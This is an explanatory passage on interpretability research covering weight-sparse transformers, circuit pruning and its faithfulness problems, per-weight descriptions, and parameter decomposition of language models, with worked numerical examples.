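Some language models also use diffusion. They start from masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two of these models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, using activations from either masked or visible positions. Replacing an early layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowered the model's loss, whereas in ordinary language models it usually raises it. A reconstruction that improves predictions still changes what the model does, so the lower loss doesn't make the SAE more faithful. They also steered the text by adding a feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps. In the deepest layer they tested, Dream scored at best 0.38 for expressing the chosen concept while staying fluent, against −0.02 for Qwen-2.5-7B, a comparable ordinary model,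 though Qwen did better in one of the middle layers. The active features could also reflect the order of generation. When the model first filled in the tokens it predicted with most confidence, the active features changed considerably and then settled, while a random order produced less change from step to step.

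## Can transformer weights be made readable?

Attribution graphs explain a model's behavior on one input at a time, whereas a correct reading of the weights would hold for every input. Researchers have tried two ways to make transformer weights readable. One is to train a new network whose weights are nearly all zero, so that there are few connections to read. The other is to split the weights of an ordinary trained network into simpler pieces.

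### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept the weights that were largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if half the weights in a matrix could stay, (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −1.2) would become (0.9, 0, 0, −1.2). A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The network starts out dense and usually reaches its final sparsity halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

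Sparsity also gives the residual stream meaningful axes. In the earlier rotation example, writing (0.71, 0.71) takes two nonzero weights, while writing (1, 0) takes one. When nonzero weights are scarce, training therefore favors storing each message in a single coordinate. Gao and colleagues used RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm so that zeros in the stream stay at zero.

To find the circuit for a task, they pruned the trained model. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. Every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a coordinate that a layer reads or writes) gets a number τ, and the node stays active only if τ is positive. Otherwise its activation is fixed at its average over the training text. An optimiser then adjusts the τ values to minimise

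$$\text{task loss}+k\,\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\tau_i>0]$$

where the sum counts the remaining nodes and *k* sets the price of each. The target was usually a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The model's weights don't change during pruning.

### A circuit that closes strings

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine connections.

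One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks by activating on an opening mark of either type. A second neuron in the same MLP encodes the type, with a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query at the final token is nearly constant, so it attends to the opening mark, where the key is large, and copies the type from there.

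Suppose the query is 2, and the key is 3 on the opening quotation mark and 0 on four other tokens. The scores are then 6 for the opening mark and 0 for each of the others, so the opening mark gets 99 per cent of the attention. If the type is 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, the head outputs about 1.98 or −1.98. The final weights turn a positive number into a closing double mark and a negative one into a closing single mark.

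The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have found this circuit from the weights without knowing the task. They are less hopeful about a second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

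The second circuit allowed a more demanding test. This circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold between these values separates nested lists from flat ones. But two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation captures something real about how the model works, comparable to the handwritten weights for InceptionV1's curve detectors, though it covers only one behaviour.

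Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same training loss. Fixing only the nodes of a sparse circuit at their average values badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### What sparsity costs

For a given width, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a worse language model. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of this extra computation is hard to avoid, because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and can't take full advantage of zeros scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights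 without losing interpretability. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, that is still a challenge.

The researchers don't expect sparse models to catch up with the most capable dense ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. In one test, they changed one channel in the sparse model from indicating a double quotation mark to indicating a single one, then passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and come from a four-layer model.

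### Do pruned circuits match the model?

A 2026 replication trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent advantage on the third. But the replication found that pruning can produce circuits the full model doesn't use.

One of the tasks was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. The author then replaced it with a nonsense version, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A language model would not normally learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about ten nodes for the real task. A large network has so many possible subsets of nodes that choosing among them is itself a form of training. Earlier work had even got good results on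 image tasks by masking parts of networks whose weights were random.

Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One was active on men's names in the full model but on women's names, with the opposite sign, after pruning. One attention head attended to the name in the full model but to all tokens equally after pruning. It still worked because the remaining value channels were close to zero on everything except names. Someone reading only the pruned circuit would miss that the full model's head attends to the name.

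The clearest failure was in generalisation. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit could also get the pronoun right by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The author pruned only on sentences of this type, then tested the circuits on pairs of names with the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on these pairs, so it can't have been relying on the opposite-gender rule alone. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits used only that rule.

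These results count against the pruning method but are little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. They may also overstate the problem for OpenAI's circuits, because the replication replaced the values of removed nodes with zero instead of their averages. This produced smaller circuits, which the author later suspected were less faithful. Gao and colleagues had cautioned that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which a researcher replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts and swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing.

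One proposed remedy is to hold the normalisation factors at the full model's values. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation would otherwise amplify what remains, so that a few nodes could have the effect of many. In the replication, this remedy made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so it isn't a complete solution. Another proposal is to remove random or deliberately awkward combinations of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, instead of always removing all of them together. The author mainly recommended agreeing on a measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

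*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) used several such controls to test whether removing weights from a trained vision transformer, which takes far less compute than sparse training, also simplifies its circuits. The circuits had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. Zhang limited how much normalisation could amplify the remaining nodes, and compared circuits only at the same level of agreement with their models.

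Removing 70 or 90 per cent of the weights made the weight matrices split more cleanly into groups, but the circuits for individual image classes were slightly larger than before. They grew from an average of 15.0 per cent of the nodes by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points in the main comparison. Without the limit on normalisation, the pruned models' circuits would have looked smaller. Zhang's result doesn't contradict the sixteenfold reduction, since a network that is sparse during most of its training can learn a different solution. But Gao and colleagues measured that reduction without these controls, so its size is less certain than the existence of readable circuits.

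### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may have other uses. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short description could cover a weight's use across the whole training distribution.

They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then looked at those passages and proposed up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a rule *f*, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds and calculated

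$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

Here *L*₀ is the normal loss, *L*_∅ the loss without the weight, and *L_f* the loss with the weight present only where the rule applies. The inverse is the result of the same calculation for the rule's opposite. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold lowers the loss to 2.008, so the inverse recovery is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8 and passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule that covers more than half of all positions fails the test automatically, because it would recover most of the effect without describing anything.

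Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's headline figure is that 12 to 31 per cent of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers have such a description. The share depends a good deal on how strict the test is:

| Model | Passes on one new sample of text (%) | Passes reliably over ten samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
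| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The replication's two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. On the stricter test, the share of describable weights is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. Part of the gap is probably because a single weight in a dense model has so little effect that there is hardly anything to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed the stricter test. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

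Descriptions of a neuron's weights can add detail to its label. One neuron in OpenAI's model is active on numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. A neuron in the stories model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its negative weights respond to "thought" and "believed", which keeps the neuron from responding to verbs of thinking.

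A rule of this type predicts when a weight matters, but not what the weight does. The rules also use only nearby words, so a weight that depended on the meaning of a passage would count as unexplained. Nearby context can still greatly improve a rule. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, while a rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83.

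### Splitting trained weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition leaves the trained network as it is and looks for a better way to divide up its weights. For example, neither the rows nor the individual entries of this matrix show that it does two separate jobs:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

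Each piece on the right reads one direction and writes one direction. For the input (1, 1), the first piece produces the whole output, (4, 4). For the input (1, −1), only the second piece contributes. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method doesn't need the individual axes to be meaningful. A matrix can also have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, which has three aims. The pieces should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each piece should be simple. The groups of channels that the Circuits researchers found in InceptionV1 were also a factorisation of weights, but their method did not favour groups that the network needs only a few of at a time. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the three aims and reduced the computation the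 approach needs by using simple pieces like those above.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete language model. For every piece *c* at every token, a separate network predicts an importance *g_c* between 0 and 1. The researchers then run the original model with altered weights:

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{T}+m_\Delta\,\Delta,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

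Here *u_c* and *v_c* are the directions that the piece writes and reads, and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay. One with an importance of 0 can be present, absent or anything in between, and so can Δ. Training minimises

$$\beta_1L_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2L_{\text{random}}+\beta_3L_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4L_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5L_{\Delta}$$

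The first two terms measure how much the altered model's predictions differ from the original's, with the free values of *m* chosen either to do as much damage as possible or at random. The other terms penalise high importances, pieces that are important too often, and a large Δ.

The adversary is meant to prevent the problem that the replication found in pruned circuits. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removes them together would classify both as irrelevant, even though removing either one alone changes the score by 5. Without the adversary, a decomposition could even contain a separate piece for every training example and reproduce all the outputs without describing the network.

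### Ten thousand pieces

Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the token embeddings. They provided 38,912 pieces, and the decomposition used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these were important at any one token. In separate runs, providing eight times as many pieces hardly changed the number used, whereas larger transcoders kept using more features. This suggests that the number of pieces used depends more on the network than on the researchers' settings.

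The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features once the researchers ignored very low importance values. The pieces also cover attention, which transcoders leave out. One query piece and one key piece, both spread over several heads, account for much of the model's tendency to attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces had very little effect.

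For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest sufficient set of pieces without an adversary and found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and two respond to the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun. When an adversary could choose which of the other pieces to switch on, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six did not include the pieces that suppress competing predictions. A search with the adversary kept 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was then 0.443. The researchers suspect that many published circuits, which were also found without an adversary, have the same flaw.

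They also edited the model by hand. One piece of it responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ":)". After they added the output direction for the letter "o" to what this piece produces, the model tended to complete emoticons as shocked faces. They chose this example because it looked easy, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

### Open difficulties

The decomposition is still a rough copy of the model. Using only the pieces with an importance above 0.5 raises the loss from 2.71 to 3.02, which the original model had already passed after 8 per cent of its training. The decomposition also withstands only a weak adversary. Its predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, and by 25.3 after 160 steps.

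Nobody knows how well a decomposition must resist an adversary. A strong enough adversary can combine interference weights, like those in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, until they overwhelm a correct explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the combinations researchers are likely to try in practice.

Knowing the pieces also doesn't explain how they work together. To connect them, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated attribution graphs, which reduce each interaction between pieces to a single number, even when that interaction depends on other pieces. They named the pieces by looking at the texts on which they were active, as researchers do for units and features. The network that predicts which pieces matter is itself a transformer that nobody has interpreted.

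The method relies on different inputs using different parts of the network. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if all of them were in use at every token. They consider the approach more or less ready for larger models, although according to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, it will probably need further changes first. The largest language model anyone has decomposed this way is less than a thousandth the size of the models that companies were offering several years earlier.
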